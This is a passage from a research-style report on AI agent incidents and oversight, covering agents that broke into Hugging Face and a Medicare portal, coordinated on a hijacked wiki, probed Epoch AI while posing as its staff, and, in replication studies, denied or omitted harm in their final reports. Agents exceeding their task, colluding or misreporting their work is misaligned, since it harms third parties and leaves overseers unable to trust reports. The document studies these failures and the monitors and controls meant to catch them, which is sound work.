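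At the hearing, Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI would now notify victims at once, even with incomplete information. He said that the week before, it had warned the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that the company is reviewing tests back to November 2025 and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend.

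The committee could question OpenAI in public, but a hearing falls short of contestation because it gives the victim no binding answer. The practical remedies came from the government itself, which closed the portal, set up a taskforce and decided to move the data to a newer system. It was still considering whether the agent's actions had broken Australian law and whether to make reporting compulsory, a change that both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome.

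### Evidence that outsiders found

Some cases reached the public because agents had left traces on open websites. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on DSE wiki, a German site that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the site to share answers during a web research task. The wiki's moderators deleted some of the posts, and the researchers recovered most of these from the edit history. Wikis are designed to let people reverse edits, so the site's owners could undo the agents' changes without OpenAI's help, though doing so still took them time.

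The researchers noticed that the activity collapsed a day after OpenAI employees learned of it. One researcher said she and her colleagues believed OpenAI had known about the activity and failed to disclose it, according to Khaleej Times' *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI replied that the researchers had refused to show it their findings before publication, and that it had mentioned such incidents in a recent report. The researchers could see what the agents posted but not their reasoning, which only OpenAI holds.

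Engineers at the startup Parse collected nearly a million shortened web links that OpenAI's agents had created between 9 and 13 July, during the Hugging Face attack (DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* carries the New York Times' account). Each link held only a fragment of information, so the number can't be compared directly with METR's 70,000 messages and files. Anyone could have collected the links without OpenAI's permission, and they cover activity outside the storage area that METR examined. OpenAI said the findings were consistent with what it was already investigating.

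The traces an agent leaves in public places don't always show whose agent it was. In October, 444's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026) reported that the research company Transluce had found failed attempts to break into a Canadian and an American government website. The methods matched earlier ones that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it could not link these attempts to them with enough certainty. A victim in that position would not know whom to ask for logs or repairs.

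OpenAI expects checking and notifying third parties to take months, and is handling the most serious cases first. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. In September it set deadlines for telling the public about incidents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* lists deadlines of six business days for cases that are ready and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties. The fixed deadlines therefore apply mainly to incidents without an outside victim.

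### Other developers and a test that reached Epoch AI

OpenAI has the most known cases, but Information Age notes that Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for intrusions into Australian government systems. It told the parliamentary committee that it had found none, but no outsider has checked that search. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, and cites an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on the institute's own tests.

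Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, which calls this the first known case of its kind. It may not have been the first, because OpenAI records that one of its agents used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May. The order in which companies disclose incidents is a poor guide to the order in which they happened, and Google acknowledged this one months after the test.

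In October, the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems supposedly from a test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems did not exist, so the task was impossible, but Trajectory Labs repeatedly told the agents never to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website. Epoch noticed and opened a message line for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours, the agents had sent 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up and 487 messages, in some of which they posed as Epoch employees.

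The message line gave Epoch evidence of what the agents were trying to do, which few other victims have had. But Epoch could not use it to settle the dispute, because the agents had no authority over their own task. People at Trajectory Labs had that authority. They discovered the problem when they read the transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site. From 26 October, Epoch consented to further tests in which agents could reach the internet. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, Trajectory Labs suspended all of these tests on 2 November and admitted failings in its procedures. Trajectory Labs had said the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Even though Epoch had watched the agents live and spoken to the people running them, it could not independently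 confirm which model they used, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

### Delays and remedies compared

| Victim | Who discovered the case | Delay | What the victim could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, and later OpenAI from a separate alert | Noticed within days; learned whose agents they were after nine days | Replace credentials and rebuild; could not recall copied data |
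| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a review of past runs | 54 days to discovery, 84 to notification | Close the portal and question OpenAI in parliament |
| DSE wiki | Moderators removed posts; outside researchers made the case public | Probably over three months until the public knew | Delete the posts |
| Epoch AI | Epoch AI, and separately Trajectory Labs | Noticed the same day; told the next morning | Block the agents, then agree terms for further tests |

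Hugging Face and Epoch AI, technology organisations that watch their systems closely, both detected the agents on their own. Services Australia did not know about the agent on its systems until OpenAI notified it. This difference fits the theory that old information makes correction harder, but the table isn't enough to test it. The Medicare agent did little and stopped, so the long delay seems to have caused no further damage. The Hugging Face agents gained wide access in under 13 hours, so even notification within 48 hours would have come too late to prevent it.

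In every row, the victim's main remedy was an action it could take on its own systems. No victim had a procedure, agreed in advance, for demanding the logs or having a third party rule on compensation.

### From tests to ordinary use

Nearly all these agents were being trained or tested. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what its models could do, and gave some agents far more computing time than customers can buy. Many tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

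When OpenAI repeated such tests after the attack, using the instructions and software from its products, the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. In each run OpenAI examined, a second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary and come from the company that sells the products. Even at a hundredth of the rate, there would be more incidents if customers ran a thousand times as many tasks.

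The Trajectory Labs test is some evidence against relying on such safeguards, because the protections built into Google's developer service were switched on. But the agents in the test had an impossible task and orders never to stop, so it can't show how often agents with ordinary instructions would do the same. Ordinary work does include impossible tasks, though, such as when a file is missing or a password doesn't work. The PocketOS agent was in that position when it deleted a live database, and the Medicare agent had been asked only to look up some figures.

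Audits would probably be harder in ordinary use. In its own tests, OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the principal, and it had kept the transcripts. A firm like the wholesaler may have no transcript of what its agent did on a customer's server, and it can't spend $500,000 a day searching for one. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because another victim's discovery prompted it to search billions of past runs. Few comparable cases are known from ordinary use, but hardly any deployers have searched their records this way.

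## Measurements and surveys of agents in use

Incident reports leave out runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how closely people usually watch agents or how often agents take irreversible actions. Usage records include those runs, but the companies that sell agents own most of the records, and outsiders can rarely check them.

### Human involvement in a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message) from the programming interface that other firms use to build agents on Claude. The second comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow a job from start to finish.

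Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' records, so they had Claude classify each call from its context, including the instructions and the conversation so far. Claude classified whether a person was involved and rated the call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. The researchers checked the results against internal data where they could. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible.

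The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes reported one who wasn't there, so at least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, probably had nobody involved at the time. However, Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results afterwards, and some of the calls came from tests with nothing real at stake. People took part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

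### What the 0.8% leaves out

In a sample of this size, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions. At that rate, the firm in the earlier calculation, whose agents take 2,000 actions a day, would take about 16 irreversible actions a day, or nearly 6,000 a year. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an e-mail to a customer, and most such e-mails presumably do no harm. But if 1% of the 6,000 were mistakes, the firm would make about one irreversible mistake a week.

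Long jobs are also more likely to include an irreversible step. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call in a job of n calls would be 1 − 0.992ⁿ, which is 33% for 50 calls and 80% for 200. Real calls aren't independent. A coding agent may edit files hundreds of times without doing anything irreversible, while a customer-service agent may send an e-mail in every job. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, and sampling by call gives long coding jobs extra weight, so the share of jobs with an irreversible step could be well above or below these figures.

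The classification also covers only the agent's own actions. Claude would probably have classed scheduling the wholesaler's nightly job as reversible, and the later deletion involved no tool call to classify. Anthropic examined its customers' calls one at a time because it can't reliably link them into sessions, so its figure can't include harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps or becomes permanent because nobody noticed it in time.

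### Approving, interrupting and clicking through

When the Claude Code records were collected, the program asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from checking each step to watching for trouble.

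That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks that need more input. Some interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing information or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also have to be watching in order to interrupt. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people watch a screen for that long. Baude, for example, was at lunch when Claude deleted his notes.

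People asked to approve every step stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue." Users accept 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but that figure alone proves little because most of the commands are probably safe. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic test described by the blog Hyrax, in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands.

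In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for its individual and team subscriptions, so the approval figures from February no longer apply to many users. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without asking for approval, and the classifier still missed 116 of the dangerous commands. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests that people read more carefully when they face one decision instead of fifty. The wholesaler's manager might well have refused a plan that mentioned deleting delivery records, though a subagent's plan may never reach a manager.

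### A company that doubled its output

Faster agents produce more work for people to review. Software developers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally examine before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their pull requests within a year.

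| Measure | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share labelled as AI-written | Near zero | About 90% |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, output rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that using AI tools multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, and a general upward trend across the company explains much of the rest of the increase. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

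The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change also fell slightly.

### Did review hold up or become shallower?

The steady revert rate could mean that review still worked, since developers would probably have had to remove more code later if reviewers had let much more bad code through. He and colleagues also looked for repairs that didn't involve a revert. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, its developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These developers were busier in general, and the small difference between the two effects could be due to chance. AI-written pull requests also drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same developer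 in the same month.

People revert only the faults they notice, so the revert rate can stay the same while faults increase. Suppose 4% of changes used to be faulty and people found half of them, giving a revert rate of 2%. If 8% are now faulty and people find a quarter, the rate is still 2%. Shallower review could cause both shifts, because reviewers would catch fewer faults and learn less about the code, which would make later faults harder to recognise. The merge rate is even weaker evidence of quality, because a company that approves changes automatically will merge most of them however good or bad they are.

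The volume figures give some support to both explanations. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Based on the table's percentages, the number with a reviewer's comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people did more careful reviewing than before. But the number that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99.

The company kept up by putting a smaller share of its changes through careful review. In 2025 the slowest tenth of merged pull requests came to take 66 hours or more, and this threshold then fell. Careful review did not regain its earlier speed. Among pull requests that a reviewer had commented on, the same threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. A firm facing the backlog in the earlier queue calculation could also reduce the share of changes it reviews carefully, and its reports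 would then show no backlog.

Overall, human review became thinner without a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed problems that take longer to appear, because their measures don't cover defects, outages or code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well placed to gain from AI because it had no limit on spending for the tools and had many recent projects, where the gains were largest.

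Studies of open-source software reach different conclusions about how closely people review AI-written changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI help were closed without explicit review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines in leading AI projects had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate. Part of that fall may be because AI tools write more lines for the same task. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than pull requests from humans, although people merged them faster.

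These results can all be true, because a few long discussions can raise the average even if most pull requests get no comments. At He and colleagues' company, review bots wrote about half of the comments, so the researchers had to exclude these to measure human attention.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different check for companies that develop AI. The people responsible for a piece of work would explain it to independent auditors without AI help, and if they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it until they could. This would test whether anyone at a firm could diagnose a fault in code that an agent wrote, which merge rates and comment counts don't measure. The article gives no results from a trial.

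### What the public can find out about controls

A firm that buys an agent needs to know in advance which records the agent keeps and how to stop it or undo its work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents for this kind of information: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Each document had to describe a system that could do more than give a single reply, in enough detail to assess at least two of the system's functions.

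One coder judged whether a document described each function clearly, described it partially, left it unclear or showed that it was absent. Recovery required a way to undo, offset, pause or repair an effect outside the agent, so retrying a failed task didn't count. A feedback form counted as clear contestability only if the document described a route to a review.

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
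|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Traces of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent checker | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery, including rollback | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 34 |

If only clear descriptions count, 37 documents describe traces and one describes contestability. Including partial descriptions narrows the gap to 60 and 29. A partial description typically mentions rollback or feedback without explaining which effects someone can undo or whether a complainant will get a reasoned answer. The grocery chain in the wholesaler example would need those details. Thirty documents clearly state that agents affect third parties, yet the only clear account of contestability comes from a general design proposal, not a description of a working agent.

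Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, so the counts don't represent agents in general, and no second coder checked the judgements. A paper about how well an agent writes code is also unlikely to describe an appeals procedure. Still, the pattern is similar in the 17 other sources, of which nine clearly describe traces, one clearly describes contestability and none clearly describes recovery. Shi and DiFranzo limit their claim to what the public can see. The controls a company describes may not work, and it may have others it doesn't describe. Railway's off-site copies, for example, saved PocketOS's data, although Crane had no assurance that he could use them.

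For products on sale, the best source is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which records 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers relied on public information and letters to the developers, only four of whom sent substantive comments, and did not test the agents' behaviour. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries.

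Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which might make a manager hesitate to act on a mild suspicion.

Records also varied, with ten agents offering detailed traces of their actions and 12 giving users either no way to monitor usage or only a notice when they reached a limit. Only seven agents published stable technical identifiers that a website could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that a website could verify where they came from. Such signatures would help in cases like the break-in attempts that Transluce couldn't attribute, but only if the agent included them.

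The information also goes out of date quickly. In June 2026 the AI Agent Index website still listed the 2025 edition as current, and two months later Anthropic changed how Claude Code, one of the 30 agents in that edition, asks for approval.

### Stated readiness and tested readiness

There seem to be no independent surveys of whether firms that use agents keep a list of them, can shut them down and can repair any damage they cause. Some surveys do cover adoption, such as a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, cited by Staufer and colleagues, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

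The available figures on recovery come from Rubrik, which sells recovery products. SC Media reports that 38% of the IT and security leaders Rubrik surveyed in 2026 expected recovery from a cyber incident to take a day or longer, up from 18% in 2024. A third expected recovery from incidents involving agents to take longer still. Nearly nine in ten wanted to be able to reverse an agent's actions without restoring whole systems, a capability Rubrik wants to sell. SC Media gives no sample size and quotes nobody from outside Rubrik about the results.

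These answers are expectations, and the increase from 18% to 38% is hard to interpret. Recovery may have become slower, or more respondents may have tried restoring a system and found out how long it takes. A firm that has never tried could give the most confident answer, much as Knight Capital's compliance department approved the firm's controls before its losses in 2012.

Rubrik also reports that 81% of the leaders found that auditing and monitoring agents took more time than the agents were meant to save. This is hard to reconcile with the doubled output at He and colleagues' company, but that company had moved much of its review to software. A firm that kept the old level of human review might have agreed with Rubrik's respondents.

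Firms could replace most of these opinions with short exercises.

| Question | What a survey records | What a test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Whether managers believe they know which agents they have | How many active accounts, passwords and scheduled jobs are missing from the firm's list |
| Shutdown | Whether a stop control exists | What is still running, and which permissions remain, an hour after someone uses it |
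| Recovery time | How long leaders expect a repair to take | Hours from a planted fault to correct records, including those customers have copied |

A drill that is announced in advance can't measure how long a fault goes unnoticed, so the firm would plant one in harmless test records and wait to see who noticed. Share trading already has something similar, since the permanent rule on market-wide halts requires industry-wide tests. Without such tests, the evidence about recovery comes mostly from accidents like the one at PocketOS. An inventory test there might have warned Crane about the token before his agent found it.

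## Experiments on what causes damage and who can be shown to have caused it

An accident report usually names a cause, but it can't show that the accident would not have happened without that cause. Replit's agent may have deleted Jason Lemkin's database because it ignored the code freeze, because it had access to live data, or because the task seemed to require changing the database. Each explanation calls for a different fix. An experimenter can test these explanations by recreating the situation, changing one element and running the agent again.

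### Rebuilding accidents with and without the suspected cause

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, did this for 96 reported incidents. Their method, ROGUE-AI, treats each report as a claim that some hazard H in the agent's surroundings makes a harm h more likely. The size of the effect for a given model is

τ = Pr(h | H present) − Pr(h | H removed).

Each test therefore has two offline copies of the same environment. In the Replit test, the agent has to repair a broken search function during a code freeze. Running the project's automated tests is a normal way to check such a repair. In the first copy, those tests use the live database and recreate one of its tables, which wipes 1,206 records. In the second (control) copy, they use a temporary database. Nothing else differs, so if agents do more harm in the first copy, the likely reason is the tests'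 use of the live database.

A program decides whether harm occurred by inspecting the final state of the files, database rows, payments, sent e-mails and network traffic. It does not use the agent's account of its work, which is a sensible precaution because agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

AI agents also did most of the work of finding reports and building tests. They began with 253 reports, corrected 76 against a more detailed source, and found two that their sources contradicted, one of them about the Swedish television season.

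Wang and colleagues ran five models from four companies, three times each in every condition. The agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions. In a test based on the Medicare intrusion, the agents used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 tests it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same tests.

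### What "reproduced" means

Wang and colleagues ran 108 tests for the 96 incidents, because some incidents received more than one test. They reproduced the harm in 96 of the 108 tests, which matches the number of incidents only by coincidence.

| How the harm was reproduced | Tests |
|---|---|
| By at least one of the five models in the main runs | 57 |
| Later, by an older or weaker model in the same test | 23 |
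| Later, after changes to the test | 16 |
| Not reproduced | 12 |

A test counted as a success if even one session caused harm. In 32 of the first 57 tests, the difference between the incident and control sessions was too large to put down to chance. In another 23, the difference was in the same direction but less certain, and the other two had no finished control. The 89% success rate therefore shows that the harm can happen, but the evidence that the blamed hazard causes it in these five models is strong for about 30% of the tests.

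The 23 tests that only older or weaker models failed cover mistakes that newer models may no longer make. The next 16 tests needed changes, and the control received the same changes. In some tests, the agent needed more turns to reach the harmful step. Others lacked a product detail that the report had left out, such as whether the interface automatically loads images in an agent's reply. An investigator without that detail could wrongly conclude that the accident was impossible.

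Most of the 12 failures involved deletions or cloud systems. Their reports gave the harmful command but little of the conversation that led to it. Failure to reproduce an incident doesn't show that the report was false. For example, if an agent makes a mistake in one of every 20 runs on average, there is a 46% chance that the mistake won't occur in 15 sessions.

Individual results also depend on who builds the test. When a different AI model rebuilt the tests without seeing the originals, the two versions agreed for only six of 11 incidents on whether the incident recurred. The overall harm rates were almost the same, at 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one incident.

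### Ordinary hazards and missing warnings

Of 72 incidents that caused harm outside research and testing, 62 had no attacker. In most of those 62, the agent was doing its task and missed something ordinary, such as a production path or an amount in the wrong unit. The tests also covered demonstrations by security researchers, which usually involve an attacker. The table leaves out three causes with four tests or fewer.

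| Root cause | Tests | Sessions with harm, by model |
|---|---|---|
| A tool or package was malicious, or changed after approval | 13 | 49–73% |
| The agent took a high-impact step without the check a human process would require | 19 | 29–44% |
| The agent left the scope of its task | 9 | 21–45% |
| The agent acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 10 | 17–21% |
| The agent broke an explicit rule | 8 | 0–30% |
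| The agent obeyed instructions hidden in outside text | 43 | 0–28% |

Differences between individual tests explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the five models explained only 2%. A firm choosing among these models would gain more from removing hazards than from its choice of model. The result doesn't extend to all models, since older ones failed tests that all five passed.

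To find out why agents took the harmful step, Wang and colleagues returned 208 harmful sessions to the moment just before it. They had the same model choose again five times with nothing changed and five times with each of several small edits. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. At least one edit passed this test in 118 sessions. The most common causes were that the task included a request for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53). In 42 other sessions, the agent went ahead despite a warning directly in front of it. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accounted for 37 of these.

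A second set of experiments reran whole sessions on the tests where each model failed most often.

| Change to the session | Sessions with harm, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| The safe method named in the task | 17–60% |
| A note stating the hazard but not its consequence | 58–82% |
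| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

The last note was a warning to the agent in the Replit test that running the tests would drop the production database. This warning worked best with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which then caused harm in one of 40 sessions. But someone has to know about a hazard to write a warning about it. Jer Crane didn't know that his token permitted deletions, and a firm that knew its tests wiped live data could run them on another database. Warnings are probably most useful where software can detect the danger, for instance by checking whether a database address belongs to the live site.

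Controls outside the model did better still. Checks such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps let harm through in 26 of 730 sessions across the five models. When Wang and colleagues changed the form of the action but kept its effect, harm got through in 98 of 352 sessions. Data-flow tracking, which follows where information came from and where it is going, let no harm through in 141 sessions, and let it through in 3 of 62 sessions when tested with similar changes.

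Requiring a user's confirmation prevented all harm in 135 sessions, but the user was a program that approved only what the task had asked for, and nobody tried to get around it. The people in Anthropic's approval test were far less reliable than this program. Confirmation may also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished seven of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) without it, though the other four models finished a larger share with it.

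### Spread from one agent to another

These tests mostly involve one agent, but Wang and colleagues recreated the earlier step of the Hugging Face attack in which agents began to communicate. They ran 70 agents in separate containers and gave half of them a task they couldn't finish without a decryption key, which had supposedly gone to another agent. When one line in a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without the key posted requests for it, the first after 62 seconds. When that line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

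A written rule against messaging other agents again made little difference, since 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. None of them received one, because no agent with a key opened the board. The experiment shows how easily agents make contact, but it doesn't measure how often contact leads to harm.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied agents in a less controlled setting. They gave six agents e-mail accounts, access to a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run programs. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The study was designed to establish which failures could occur, so the results contain no failure rates.

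In one test, a researcher who didn't own the agents told two of them to answer each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating their work, and one scheduled a job to keep checking for messages indefinitely. In another test, an agent asked to watch a file started two background programs with no end condition, which, like the wholesaler's nightly job, could keep running without the agent. It then reported that the set-up was complete.

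The nine-day exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, while single transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions, so the exchange is better evidence of persistence than of waste. The agents also rarely started long projects without detailed instructions. Faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this, because many scheduled tasks never ran.

Some repairs in the study were incomplete, and the agents' reports did not show this. One agent said it had deleted a confidential e-mail, but it had only wiped its own mail program's settings. The message stayed in the online mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the program. Another time, the agent removed people's names from its memory file while its current conversation still contained them, so an engineer who rolled back the file would have missed the second copy.

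An agent can also introduce an error into correct information it receives. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents looking for the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error went into the final answer. Guo and colleagues had a model judge whether agents faithfully used what they received at such handoffs. In runs of one system where researchers had planted an error, the model found a fault in 70% of the handoffs it examined at the step that caused the failure, and in 4% of those it examined at earlier steps.

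The signal was much weaker in naturally occurring failures, where 11.9% of decisions with a fault at the handoff had caused the failure, compared with 5.2% of other decisions. These figures help locate where an error entered, but they don't measure how many further errors each faulty change causes, which is needed for the growth calculation.

Errors stored in memory may be even harder to remove, because an agent can turn one false entry into a summary, a routine and a message to another agent. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers on agents that store and reuse experience, and found little evidence about repairing material derived from a false entry. They point out that blocking one harmful action doesn't show that its cause is gone, and ask researchers to test repairs again after the agent resumes work.

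### Naming the responsible agent and step

People can also blame the wrong cause even when they watched the events. Shapira and colleagues designed their message test after an owner saw two agents that seemed to be answering each other endlessly and shut one down. A person had actually been prompting them every few messages.

The first widely used benchmark for this kind of diagnosis, Who&When (2025), contains 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). Experts agreed on the responsible agent and step in each log, so a diagnosis can be marked right or wrong. The aim is to find the "decisive error", which *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a step whose correction would have let the run succeed. If several steps meet that definition, the earliest is treated as the decisive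 error.

The logs in Who&When record what each agent produced but leave out what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes it impossible to reliably identify the cause of failure in at least 21% of cases. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with complete inputs, outputs and settings. Guo and colleagues tested their method on Who&When and a successor, Who&When Pro, whose failures come from planted errors.

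| Benchmark and evidence | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full logs | 66% | 30% |
| TraceElephant, full logs and reruns | 67% | 33% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One system | 59% | 31% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One system | 84% | 81% |

The investigators in the TraceElephant rows were language models that had the correct answer to the failed task. Without that answer, their accuracy with full logs fell to 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for identifying the step. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

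Better logs help, but even with full logs the models named the wrong step about 70% of the time. In the two Magentic-One rows, which use the same method on the same system of agents, accuracy fell from 81% with planted errors to 31% with natural ones. The tasks may also have differed, and the lower figure rests on only 58 logs. Still, a tool that finds planted faults may not diagnose a firm's real accidents equally well.

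Experts don't always agree on which agent or step caused a failure either. The people who labelled TraceElephant initially had agreement scores of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled uncertain cases by discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the assumption that a failure has one responsible step, and offers a benchmark that allows several interpretations of the same log.

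Part of the disagreement comes from using different rules to assign blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent whose job is to check facts lets it through. Under the earliest-error rule, the first agent is to blame, because correcting the invention would have saved the run. TraceElephant instead blames the checker, because the run could still recover until the checker failed. At the wholesaler, the earliest-error rule would probably put the blame on the subagent that loosened the access rule. Under TraceElephant's rule, the main agent would be to blame if it had been responsible for checking its subagents' changes. Neither rule determines which company must pay, which is what the grocers need to know.

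### Five conditions for a defensible audit

Naming the responsible party is only one part of an audit. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold before an auditor can defend a verdict.

| Condition | What the auditor must establish | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | The log shows a database query but omits its content and result |
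| Lifecycle coverage | The circumstances of the action | The log shows an e-mail but omits an earlier blocked attempt and the approval of a second version |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | A tool requires prior approval, but the log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who set the action in motion | The log names the agent that retrieved private data but not the agent that delegated the task |
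| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is genuine | Anyone with access can edit the log without leaving a trace |

Keeping more entries of the same kind can't fix the third example, because an auditor can't tell from a log that never records approvals whether anyone approved the action. Integrity supports the other four conditions, and METR couldn't confirm the integrity of the message board in the Hugging Face investigation.

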